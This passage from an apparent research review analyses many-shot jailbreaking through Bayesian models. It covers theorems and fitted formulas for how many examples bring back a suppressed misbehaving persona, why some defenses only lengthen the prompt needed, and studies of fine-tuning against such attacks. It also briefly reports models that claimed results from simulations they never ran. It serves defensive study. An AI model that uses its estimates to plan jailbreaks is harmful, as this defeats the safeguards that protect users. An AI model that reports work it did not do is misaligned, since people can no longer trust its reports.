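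Some of their other results don't fit the simple sum of evidence. The order of the examples doesn't affect a sum, but reordering the same four examples changed one network's accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some settings, the first few examples also lowered accuracy before further ones raised it. Xie and colleagues suspected that the prompt's unfamiliar format caused the initial drop. A real shot curve can therefore begin with a dip that the two-persona formula can't produce.

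### A guaranteed prompt length

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied similar reasoning to unwanted behavior and derived a definite prompt length. They give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behavior such as politeness, and describe a model by the expected score of its next sentence. They then write the probability that the model assigns to any text as a mixture:

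P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. Here α serves as the prior on the misbehaving persona.

The theorem needs α to be greater than zero. It also assumes that P₋ is bad after every possible prompt, with an expected score that never rises above some negative number γ. Finally, text sampled from P₋ must favor P₋ over P₊ by an average of more than β per sentence, measured as a log likelihood ratio, however much text has come before. Under these assumptions, there is a prompt of

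(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved component.

The proof starts with text sampled from P₋. After n sentences, the average evidence in favor of P₋ is more than βn, so at least one text of that length must contain more than βn. The model's expected score after a text differs from that of P₋ by at most 2 · (1 − α)/α · P₊(text)/P₋(text). This bound shrinks as the evidence grows, so a large enough n brings the gap below ε.

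With β = ln 2 (the same evidence per sentence as in the table) and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a prompt of about 15 sentences when α is one in a thousand and about 25 when it is one in a million. These lengths are about five sentences above the corresponding crossover numbers because they are for nearly complete conversion rather than even odds. The bound that Wei and colleagues derived later in 2023 for harmful examples has the same form, with ln 2 in place of ln 4.

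Any probability distribution can be split into two parts in many ways, so the theorem's strong assumptions are not the mixture but that one part is permanently bad and that the two parts never become hard to tell apart. The theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists, although Wolf and colleagues also prove that most texts sampled from P₋ work if they are somewhat more than twice as long. The formula gives an upper limit on the length needed, so it cannot certify that a model is safe against shorter prompts. If α is small enough, the guaranteed prompt may not fit in the context window, which could offer some protection.

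Several common defenses only lengthen the prompt needed to bring back a suppressed behavior. A standing instruction to behave well raises the guaranteed length roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's polite replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to supply more text to offset them. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/β to the guaranteed length.

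Wolf and colleagues also estimated the quantities for Llama models. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they used copies fine-tuned to display the unwanted behavior in its place. They give possible values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β, which puts the crossover at roughly one to six sentences. For one behavior in Llama 2 13B chat, they estimated three sentences, close to the number at which the model's behavior changed.

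Many-shot jailbreaks needed dozens or hundreds of exchanges. The difference comes largely from β, because even with a β of 5, a single sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. Text from a fine-tuned copy probably differs from the chat model's usual text in style as well as in behavior, which would raise β without making the behavior easier to recognize. The number of sentences found this way therefore can't be compared with a number of question-and-answer examples.

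### A formula with a ceiling

Arora and colleagues derived a formula for the entire curve. Suppose a prompt repeats the same example n times. Let P+ be the probability of this example under the demonstrated behavior's distribution, P− its probability under the default distribution, and ρ+ and ρ− the priors on these two distributions. The signs are the reverse of those used by Wolf and colleagues, because the plus sign here marks whatever behavior the examples demonstrate, even if it is harmful.

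Each example multiplies the weight of the demonstrated distribution by P+ and the weight of the default by P−. After n examples, the weights are therefore ρ+ (P+)^n and ρ− (P−)^n. The probability of seeing the behavior again is the weighted average of P+ and P−:

p(n) = [ρ+ (P+)^(n+1) + ρ− (P−)^(n+1)] / [ρ+ (P+)^n + ρ− (P−)^n]

Real examples contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so there is no reason for one example to count as exactly one Bayesian update. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by the efficiency coefficient k, the number of updates that an example is worth:

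p(n) = [ρ+ (P+)^(kn+1) + ρ− (P−)^(kn+1)] / [ρ+ (P+)^(kn) + ρ− (P−)^(kn)]

This is the two-persona calculation again, with log odds of ln(ρ+/ρ−) + kn · ln(P+/P−). The learning speed is k · ln(P+/P−). As the number of examples grows, p(n) approaches its ceiling, P+.

The predicted number of examples depends heavily on the coefficient k. Suppose the misbehaving persona gives the callous answer 90% of the time and the assistant gives it 1% of the time. If k is 1, each example multiplies the odds by 90, and two examples are enough to overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000. A model would need 50 examples at this rate only if its prior odds were about 1 to 10^98, and it is hard to believe that any training produces odds that low. If k is 0.15, however, each example only doubles the odds, and overcoming the same prior of 1 to 1,000 takes ten examples. So the simplest Bayesian theory predicts the shape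 of the curve but tends to predict far too few examples, and a small k corrects this. In small networks trained on artificial data, Arora and colleagues found that k roughly increased with the length of the examples, as expected if longer examples are more informative.

In the same example with k at 0.15, a test without examples reveals little about the prior. The callous answer has a starting probability of 1.09% if the prior on the misbehaving persona is one in a thousand, and 1.00% if it is one in a million. Nearly all of that probability comes from the assistant's occasional lapses, so the two models look almost identical until they are given examples. The first model then reaches its threshold at about ten examples and the second at about twenty.

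The derivation's main simplification is to treat all examples as identical. A real prompt contains different questions, some of which give much stronger evidence than others, so the formula can describe only average behavior, which can be misleading. If half of the test questions cross over at 5 examples and the other half at 50, the average rises to about one half, levels off, and then rises again near 50. A single S-shaped curve fitted to those results would be much too gradual, and its crossover number might not match any of the questions.

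### When later examples count for less

GPT-4's results in the 2023 few-shot experiments cast some doubt on the assumption, used so far, that every example counts equally. The log odds that it would comply rose by about 4.4 between 5 and 10 examples, by 1.5 between 10 and 15, and by 0.1 between 15 and 20. Either later examples provided less evidence or the compliance rate was close to a ceiling of about 80%.

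Bigelow and colleagues built diminishing evidence into their model. They assume that a persona's log-likelihood drops in proportion to the number of answers in the prompt that don't match it. When all N examples match the suppressed persona, its log-likelihood doesn't drop at all, while that of the default drops in proportion to N. This alone would give the steady accumulation of the two-persona case. They then multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−a), where a lies between 0 and 1:

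log odds = b + g N^(1−a)

p(N) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + g N^(1−a))))

Here b is the log prior odds, which is negative for a suppressed behavior, and g sets the strength of the evidence. The paper's full model also has a term for direct changes to the network's internal activations. That term is zero when only examples are used. One equation in the paper reverses the signs of both terms, which with the usual S-shaped function would make the behavior rarer as examples accumulate. The version here matches the paper's final formula for the log odds.

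Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover number:

N* = (−b / g)^(1/(1−a))

With g = 1 and a = 0.5, the first example multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and the hundredth by only about 1.05. The table compares the resulting crossover numbers with those when every example doubles the odds.

| Prior odds | N* if every example doubles the odds | N* with g = 1 and a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 10 | 48 |
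| 1 to 1,000,000 | 20 | 191 |
| 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 429 |

Without a discount on later examples, each thousandfold cut in the prior odds raises the crossover number by ten. With the discount, cutting the odds from 1:1,000 to 1:1,000,000 raises it by 143, and the next thousandfold cut raises it by 238. The first of these cuts doubles −b, which multiplies the crossover number by 2^(1/(1−a)), or four in this case. Training that lowers the prior therefore protects a model much more if the model discounts later examples.

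The crossover number is also sensitive to a. For prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and g = 1, it is about 80 when a is 0.4, 191 when a is 0.5 and 709 when a is 0.6. A small error in estimating the discount can easily change the crossover number more than a large difference in the prior would.

One explanation for the discount is that the examples are correlated. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) gives this explanation, using the same formula for N* to describe how language models infer the structure of a graph from their context. A sensible Bayesian reader would give ten newspaper reports copied from one agency story less weight than ten independent reports, and a hundred similar examples in a prompt might deserve the same discount. The paper also proposes that more complex hypotheses have lower priors. If this applies to personas too, a behavior could take many examples to elicit because it is complicated,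 even if post-training did nothing to suppress it.

Bigelow and colleagues instead derive the discount from the power law. They take the NLL of the nth example to exceed the floor by A/n^a. Summing this excess over N examples gives approximately A/(1−a) · N^(1−a), which they use as the accumulated evidence, so g = A/(1−a). They borrowed the method from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which used it to estimate how many updates an ideal Bayesian learner would need to reduce the loss as much as a network does in N training updates. Applying the method to examples in a prompt is an additional assumption.

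Wolf and colleagues had already considered how their theorem changes if the difference between the two components fades as the text grows. If the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks as β/n^η, with η below 1, the total evidence still grows without limit, roughly as n^(1−η). Some finite prompt can therefore overcome any prior above zero, although it may have to be very long. The guarantee fails if the evidence fades fast enough. For instance, if the nth example contributed only 1/n², the total could never exceed about 1.64, enough to multiply the odds by about five. No prompt of any length could then overcome prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

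### What this implies for the power law

With two personas to choose between, the NLL eventually falls exponentially, as in the experiment with three coins, whereas Anil and colleagues measured a power law. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, the NLL of M is 6.9 with no examples, 0.68 with ten and about 0.001 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty examples divides the NLL by roughly 700, while a power law with an exponent of 0.4 would reduce it by 24%. On logarithmic scales, the Bayesian curve is nearly flat at first and then falls steeply.

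Discounting the evidence makes the drop in NLL less steep but doesn't remove it. In the model of Bigelow and colleagues with g = 1, a = 0.5 and the same prior, the NLL falls from about 0.7 at 48 examples to 0.001 at 191. Under the power law assumed in deriving the discount, it would only have halved. The derivation is inconsistent if taken literally, because it assumes a power law but produces a curve that falls faster than any power law.

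The letter a can also cause confusion, because a larger a means faster learning in the power law but slower accumulation of evidence in the formula for the log odds. It is safest to treat the discount as a number fitted to data and not to compare it with the exponents that Anil and colleagues reported.

A Bayesian learner does produce a power law if its evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, as it would if the nth example contributed g/n. The log odds are then b + g ln n, and once the behavior has become likely, the NLL is approximately

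NLL ≈ e^(−b) · n^(−g)

This has the same form as the measured law, with C = 1/(prior odds), an exponent of g and no floor. Lowering the prior raises the line without changing its slope, and slower learning makes the line less steep. Anil and colleagues interpreted the intercept and the exponent this way, and in this special case their interpretation is exact for the tail of the curve.

The crossover number in this case is (1/prior odds)^(1/g), so each thousandfold cut in the prior odds multiplies it by 1,000^(1/g). With g = 2, that factor is about 32, and the crossover number is about 32 examples for prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and about 1,000 examples for 1 to 1,000,000. This relationship has the same form as the earlier rule that doubling C multiplies the number of examples by 2^(1/a), with g in place of a.

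Averaging over questions can also produce a power law. Suppose that the NLL on each question falls exponentially, as e^(−rn), and that the rate r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The average is then (1 − e^(−n))/n. Beyond about five examples, this is almost exactly 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1, although no single question follows a power law. This happens because the questions the model learns fastest soon contribute almost nothing, so the slowest ones determine the average. A straight line on the plot is therefore compatible with a model that simply chooses between two personas on every question, as long as the examples are much stronger evidence for some questions than for others.

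These possibilities lead to very different forecasts for longer prompts. If the prior odds were reduced from 1:1,000 to 1:1,000,000, a jailbreak would need 10 more examples if each one doubles the odds, 143 more with the discount of 0.5, and nearly 970 more if evidence grows logarithmically with g = 2. At the roughly 340 tokens per exchange estimated for the longest prompts of 2024, 10 more examples would add about 3,400 tokens and 970 would add about 330,000.

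## How well the Bayesian formulas fit real models

Different formulas give very different forecasts for longer prompts, and only measured shot curves can show which one to trust. Two groups have fitted Bayesian formulas to such curves, and others have tested more directly whether models update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires. The Bayesian formulas fit well on yes-or-no questions, but formulas with no prior or likelihood fit about equally well. The direct tests suggest that models follow Bayes' rule approximately at best.

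### Four formulas on artificial text

Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with three rivals. Two came from Anil and colleagues: the power law, and the modified version that stays flat for short prompts, known as the bounded power law. The third was a logistic formula of their own:

NLL = C / (1 + (n/n_c)^a) + F

Here n_c plays the same role as in the bounded power law, and the two formulas usually give similar results.

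Each formula's normalized error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and measured probabilities, divided by the average measured probability. If the average is 50% and the formula is typically off by 5 percentage points, the normalized error is 0.1. Because this measure uses probabilities rather than negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), a formula can fit the early part of a suppressed behavior's curve badly and still have a low error.

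They began with artificial text, for which they knew the true prior. Following a design by Xie and colleagues, they generated the text from five hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Each document came from one of the five, picked with equal probability, so the true prior for each was 20%. They trained small transformers (the network design behind most language models) on this text, gave them prompts in which every example came from the same process, and recorded the probability they assigned to each example's correct last symbol. Only the five transformers with at least three layers, which had 22 to 114 million parameters, learned from the examples.

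The priors from the Bayesian fits were noisy but roughly equal, as they should be. This check isn't possible for commercial models, because nobody knows their true prior over personas.

On complete curves, all four formulas had errors of 0.027 or 0.028. Their errors differed more when Arora and colleagues fitted only the beginning of each curve and forecast the rest. The table gives the forecast error, averaged over the five networks.

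| Share of the curve used for fitting | Bayesian | Power | Bounded power | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The Bayesian law forecast best from the first 5% of the curve, which was only about five examples when the examples were longest. With 10% of the curve, the power law did as well, and with half of it the formulas were indistinguishable. The early advantage could still be valuable, since a developer would most like to forecast the effect of a long prompt from a few short ones.

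However, the advantage depends on a simplification. With five processes, the full Bayesian law has 31 numbers to fit, because it needs the probability of each process's examples under every other process. Arora and colleagues cut this to 16 by assuming that each process gives the same probability to examples from any of the other four. The power law has 15 and the other two rivals have 20. The full version fitted complete curves as well as any rival, but its error when forecasting from the first 5% was 0.182, the worst of all. Bayes' rule alone doesn't make a formula good at forecasting, and having few numbers to fit may matter just as much.

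All four formulas also fit less well after post-training. Errors on complete curves rose to about 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and about 0.085 after preference optimization. The formulas are therefore least accurate for the kind of model that jailbreaks target.

### Seven instruct models

Arora and colleagues then ran six tests on seven instruct models from Google's Gemma family and Meta's Llama family, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests were three sets of yes-or-no questions about malign traits, two sets of reasoning questions, and harmful requests from HarmBench. For each model and test, they built 50 prompts with as many examples as fit into a context window of 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. They discarded the last tenth of each window because many models got worse near the end. On HarmBench, they measured the probability of one fixed opening phrase that signals compliance,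 rather than judging whole answers.

The table gives the average normalized error when each formula was fitted to the whole curve.

| Formula | All six tests | Trait questions | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.622 |
| Bayesian | 0.163 | 0.054 | 0.622 |
| Bounded power | 0.164 | 0.050 | 0.645 |
| Power | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.656 |

Most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law differed significantly only from the logistic formula, which did slightly better. The Bayesian law's small lead over the power law comes from a single case, Gemma 7B on HarmBench, where its error was 0.42 and the power law's was 0.63. Without that case, both have an average error of 0.156.

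The fit depended far more on the type of question than on the formula. On the trait questions, the Bayesian law's error ranged from 0.008 to 0.11, and on HarmBench from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.21 for Gemma 2B. An error above 1 means that the typical miss is larger than the average probability. The HarmBench errors may be high partly because misses are measured relative to that average. A miss of one percentage point counts as an error of 1 if the average probability is 1%, but only about 0.01 if it is close to 100%. The misses on HarmBench could be small in absolute terms, but a fit this loose is still little help in estimating how many examples would make a model comply if it rarely does so.

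The paper's abstract says that Bayesian laws "accurately predict" when suppressed behaviors will return. For the instruct models, this refers to how well the formulas fit curves that the researchers had already measured in full. They tested forecasting only on the small networks. They also acknowledge that they have not proved language models are Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well.

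### Predicting the crossover number

Bigelow and colleagues came closer to making a real prediction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona's yes-or-no answers while steering the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations. Steering makes the persona more or less likely from the start, depending on which way the model is steered. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds, just as a different prior would, so it moves the crossover number N*.

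For each of five personas, they measured the model's answers at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random prompts each time. They then fitted the formula's four parameters with a few neighboring steering strengths left out, predicted the results for those strengths, and repeated this until they had predicted every strength once. The correlations between prediction and measurement are below.

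| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also fit well on Llama 3.1 70B (0.98 for the probabilities) and on a task where the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It was less accurate for traits that the model already tends to express (0.87). With very strong steering, the pattern disappeared and the answers drifted toward 50%, even with many examples in the prompt.

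It is impressive that four numbers account for 725 measurements, and the results support the idea that the effects of examples and steering add up in the log odds. The study also shows that the formula can fill in the results for a missing steering strength. But every fit included results from all prompt lengths up to 128 examples, so the study doesn't show whether results from prompts of up to 16 examples would have been enough to locate a crossover at 100.

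Correlation can also be high when the predictions are inaccurate. It would still be 1 if every predicted crossover number were twice the true one. Steering spreads the crossover numbers over a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be for unsteered models with similar priors.

Bigelow and colleagues point out that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual results. A developer looking for the shortest prompt that brings a behavior back would therefore also need to know how much results vary from prompt to prompt. The personas were all tested with one-word answers, and the poor fits on HarmBench are a reason not to assume that the formula is as accurate for harmful requests.

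### The martingale test

Different ways of learning can produce the same curve, so a good fit can't establish whether in-context learning is Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) instead tested a property that every Bayesian learner must have if it ignores the order of its observations.

Suppose a model has read 50 flips of a coin and gives heads a probability of 30% on the next flip. It then generates 25 more flips, adding each one to its prompt, and predicts again. The probability may change in any single run, but the average over many runs should be 30%, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for any prior, so an unusual prior can't explain a model's failure to satisfy it.

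Falck and colleagues tested six models from 2023 or earlier, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more common with 100 generated flips. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on simple invented patient records. In some models, uncertainty shrank too slowly as data accumulated. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

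The test can rule out exact Bayesian updating, but a model that is only approximately Bayesian can easily fail it. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short series and looked for large violations because small errors add up over a long series of generated flips. If a model deviates on 1% of steps, the chance of at least one deviation is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. The test also assumes that order is irrelevant, so a Bayesian learner that allowed for the coin being swapped halfway through would fail it.

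The drift matters less for many-shot jailbreaking, because the examples in the prompt are fixed in advance and the model generates only the last answer. Sensitivity to order is a bigger problem, because the crossover number then varies with how the examples are arranged.

Two later papers adapt the test. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies it to ordinary questions, where nobody knows the correct probabilities, and checks only whether a model's successive predictions are consistent. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies it to written reasoning. If a model that initially leans toward "yes" predictably becomes more confident of "yes" as it reasons, the reasoning is entrenching its first answer, since a Bayesian learner's change of mind can't be predicted from its initial belief.

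### Coin flips and fading evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favorable conclusion from a similar task. They read the probabilities of heads and tails directly from small open models, all of which favored heads before seeing any flips. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Actual flips had more influence, and three noticeably improved the predictions, although even a hundred did not remove the error completely.

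One experiment tested how the models update by giving them 100 coin flips, with a 75% chance of heads for the first 50 and a 25% chance for the rest. A standard Bayesian learner, which counts all flips equally, adapted too slowly to match the models. The match was much better when each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ below 1. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruct version of Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruct version of Mistral 7B.

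Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and attribute most of the errors to the models' priors, but for many of the models the discount is large. The weights of all past flips add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which is about 11 flips when γ is 0.91 and 1.4 when it is 0.31. A learner with such a short memory would also fail the martingale test, which requires that order not matter, so the two studies disagree less about how models behave than about whether to call that behavior Bayesian.

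Unlike the discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a fixed γ limits the total evidence, so a behavior with a low enough prior would never return. The measured jailbreaks don't fit that prediction, because Claude 2.0 was still becoming more compliant at the longest prompts. The short memory may result from the test, since a model has good reason to favor recent flips when the coin changes halfway through. *BayesBench* (2026) uses a format closer to a many-shot prompt, with each flip in a separate conversation turn.

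### How far from Bayesian?

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (2025), Chlon, Khamis and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian updating, and they measure how much larger the models' prediction error is than an ideal Bayesian learner's. After 256 coin flips, the extra error was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. Predicting 58% when the correct probability is 50% gives an extra error of about 0.02 bits.

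They also checked whether a simpler, non-Bayesian rule could explain the predictions. This rule predicts whatever frequency has appeared so far, so after four heads in a row it gives tails no chance. After four flips, the 7B model's predictions were 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to this rule's. The gap was 0.007 bits after 16 flips and had disappeared after 256, because the two rules' predictions become nearly the same. Only short prompts can distinguish them, so a close match after hundreds of observations is weak evidence that a model is Bayesian.

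The order effects seem to come mainly from how a transformer encodes each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues made every example appear to occupy the same position, the variation between orderings fell by a factor of about 21. Small networks they trained without position information showed no order effects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, reordering the examples typically changed the probability of the correct answer by less than two percentage points. If the same held for examples of misbehavior, their order would rarely change the crossover number by much, but the study did not test suppressed behaviors.

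### Predictions and stated beliefs

Other studies examine models' beliefs rather than their predictions. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable models update the probabilities they assign to propositions more consistently with the theorem when given new evidence.

The most recent test, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), also varied whether models could reason in writing before answering. In one task, a model had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results. It received the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and had to state how likely each of eight classes was. In the other, it played twenty questions about animals. Without written reasoning, all five open models updated poorly. By the end, they gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage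 points lower than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

The same protein task was nearly trivial for recent models when they reasoned in writing, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal learner throughout. The models wrote out Bayes' rule and did the arithmetic. A harder version required simulation, and the models recognized this but reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved this version once it could run code.

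These results show that a model can carry out a Bayesian calculation when it can reason before answering. They reveal little about most of the shot-curve experiments, in which a model reads a hundred examples and immediately gives a one-word answer. The poor results without reasoning don't settle how models behave in those experiments either, because Filbry and colleagues asked for an explicit list of probabilities. Chlon and colleagues instead measured the probability of the next symbol, which pretraining teaches a model to predict accurately. A model can make nearly Bayesian predictions without being able to state the beliefs that would justify them, and a shot curve measures only the predictions.

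## What post-training changes: starting probability, learning speed or ceiling

The most direct way to find out how safety training affects a shot curve is to measure the curve before and after further training. Anil and colleagues did this and saw no change in learning speed, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the curve almost completely. Arora and colleagues claim that instruction tuning changes only the prior, but in their own fits to a widely used open model, the ceilings change too.

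### Curves measured during training

Anil and colleagues tracked the NLL of harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on ordinary conversations. They plotted insults for both kinds of training and deception for reinforcement learning. In each case, the line on the logarithmic plot moved up as training went on but did not become less steep. The intercept rose and the exponent did not fall. (One figure caption in the paper has the intercept falling, but this is a slip. The text has it rising, as it must when harmful answers become less likely.)

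A higher line with the same slope only multiplies the number of examples needed. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a model with a short context window, but they doubt it is a lasting defense for models with long ones.

Some of the rise in the intercept may have nothing to do with suppression. Reinforcement learning can change a model's effective temperature, which is how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens. If a model puts more probability on its most likely wording, every other wording gets less, harmful or not. The researchers recomputed the insult curve for Claude 2.0 at six temperatures. Even the best one lowered the curve much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so temperature explains little of the rise. A change in style is harder to rule out. The researchers attributed the rising NLL of harmless answers in a related experiment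 to such a change, which would presumably also raise the NLL of insults written by another model.

There is a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to leave the learning speed alone. Developers usually reward good answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use a standard result about the best possible outcome of such training:

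P_after(answer | prompt) ∝ P_before(answer | prompt) × e^(β × reward)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If every harmful answer earns Δ less reward than every acceptable one, training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by e^(−βΔ). When βΔ = 6.9, the odds fall by a factor of about 1,000. If this factor is the same however many examples the prompt contains, training changes only the prior. The log odds fall by the same amount at every prompt length, and each example still adds as much evidence as before.

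The argument holds only if the reward gap doesn't depend on the examples and training reaches the optimum for long prompts as well as short ones. Ordinary safety training probably includes few prompts with hundreds of examples of misbehavior, so its effect on such prompts depends on how the network generalizes.

### Training on short many-shot prompts

Anil and colleagues therefore tried training directly on many-shot prompts. In their supervised training data, the example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful. The model learned to produce a good final answer in all eight combinations. The training prompts had 1 to 10 examples, and the researchers then measured the curve on prompts with up to 30.

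Even after about a billion tokens of this training, the exponent for harmful answers had hardly changed. The intercept rose, so a harmful answer became less likely after any given number of examples, but further examples kept making it more likely. For good answers, by contrast, the exponent approached zero with enough training. The curve flattened because the model had already learned to give such answers, so extra examples had little effect. A flat curve can therefore mean either that examples no longer work or that the model already behaves that way without them.

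The reinforcement learning version used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. The researchers replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts containing up to 10 examples, and a model trained on human preferences penalized harmful responses. Up to 200 steps of training raised the intercept for harmful answers but did not affect the exponent. The results were qualitatively the same when as many as half of the training prompts were many-shot attacks.

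The researchers also saw no significant change in the floor of the power law, which, if right, means that training did not lower the ceiling either. But a floor is visible only once the curve starts to level off, and prompts with 30 examples may be too short to reach that point. The researchers do not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

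Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on only about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts containing 8 to 65 insulting answers or 8 to 49 answers to harmful requests. Each of these prompts ended with a good answer, and the model trained only on that answer. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

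They tested the result with up to 48 examples on new questions from the two sources used in training, and on two sets of harmful requests from other sources. The slopes in the table are changes in the logarithm of the NLL, apparently per doubling of the number of examples. A slope of zero means more examples have no effect, and a positive slope means they make the harmful answer less likely. The last two columns show the share of answers that a judging model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate after the longest prompts.

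| Test set | Source used in training | Slope after fine-tuning | Appropriate before | Appropriate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Yes | +0.001 | 4% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | Yes | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | No | +0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | No | +0.002 | 79% | 96% |

In the insult tests, 98% of answers were appropriate both before and after fine-tuning when the prompt contained no examples. With 48 examples, the original model almost always insulted the user, while the fine-tuned model never did. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the model's response to examples far more than its default behavior. Anil and colleagues found the opposite.

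Ackerman and Panickssery used a parity task to check that the fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. Each example was a string of sixteen ones and zeros followed by "even" or "odd" for each digit. The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the task from up to 64 examples. The original and fine-tuned models performed almost identically.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test that resembles the number puzzles in the training data. It doesn't show whether the model would still follow harmless examples in which the assistant changes its manner, such as answering gruffly for a play. The fine-tuned model also did slightly worse in ordinary use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared answers in long everyday conversations, it chose the original model's in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%, although it rated both acceptable when judging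 them separately.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data. In half of their many-shot prompts, the invented conversation sat inside the user's message, with makeshift labels instead of the model's real role tags. They write that without these prompts, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Training on these prompts may teach the model to ignore examples of misbehavior wherever they appear.

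The difference in prompt lengths is at least as important. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they tested whether the training carried over to prompts three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 examples and tested on up to 48, so hardly any of their tests went beyond the lengths seen in training. Both results could be correct, because fine-tuning may protect a model well at the lengths it was trained on and much less well at longer ones. The teams also used different models, and neither tried its method on the other's.

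A lower prior alone can also keep the curve nearly flat up to 48 examples, even if the learning speed hasn't changed. In the earlier example with discounted evidence, cutting the prior odds a thousandfold moved the crossover number from 48 to 191. At 48 examples, the misbehaving persona has a probability of only 0.1% in the model with the lower prior. If the assistant persona gives bad answers 1% of the time, the model's overall rate of bad answers rises only from 1.0% to 1.1% over those 48 examples.

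The positive slopes are better evidence that the fine-tuning changed more than the prior. On the second set of harmful requests, each doubling of the number of examples made the harmful answer less likely. A smaller prior can delay the examples' effect but can't reverse it, so the fine-tuned model must be using a long run of harmful exchanges as evidence that a refusal comes next.

In Bayesian terms, the training may have added a third possibility besides the assistant and the misbehaving persona. In this one, someone has invented a record of misbehavior and the real assistant then declines. Harmful examples are just as likely in an invented record as in a genuine one, so adding more of them doesn't favor one over the other. A model with a high enough prior on the invented record would keep refusing however long the prompt became. Neither study tested this explanation.

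The curve still sloped downward on the first set of harmful requests, for which Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 examples. The projection is rough. If we extrapolate from the value they report at 48 examples, the published uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of about 240 to 480. A prompt of the projected length would not fit in the context window they assumed, but Llama 3.1 can process up to 128,000 tokens (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*), about four times as many as the prompt would need.

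Kim and colleagues also note that Meta had already fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery therefore started from a model that had already received some training of this kind, and 48 examples were still enough to make nearly all of its answers insulting. Evidently, not every form of targeted fine-tuning works. The most useful next experiment would be to compare the two recipes on the same model, using prompts much longer than those in training.

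### Training small networks with a known prior

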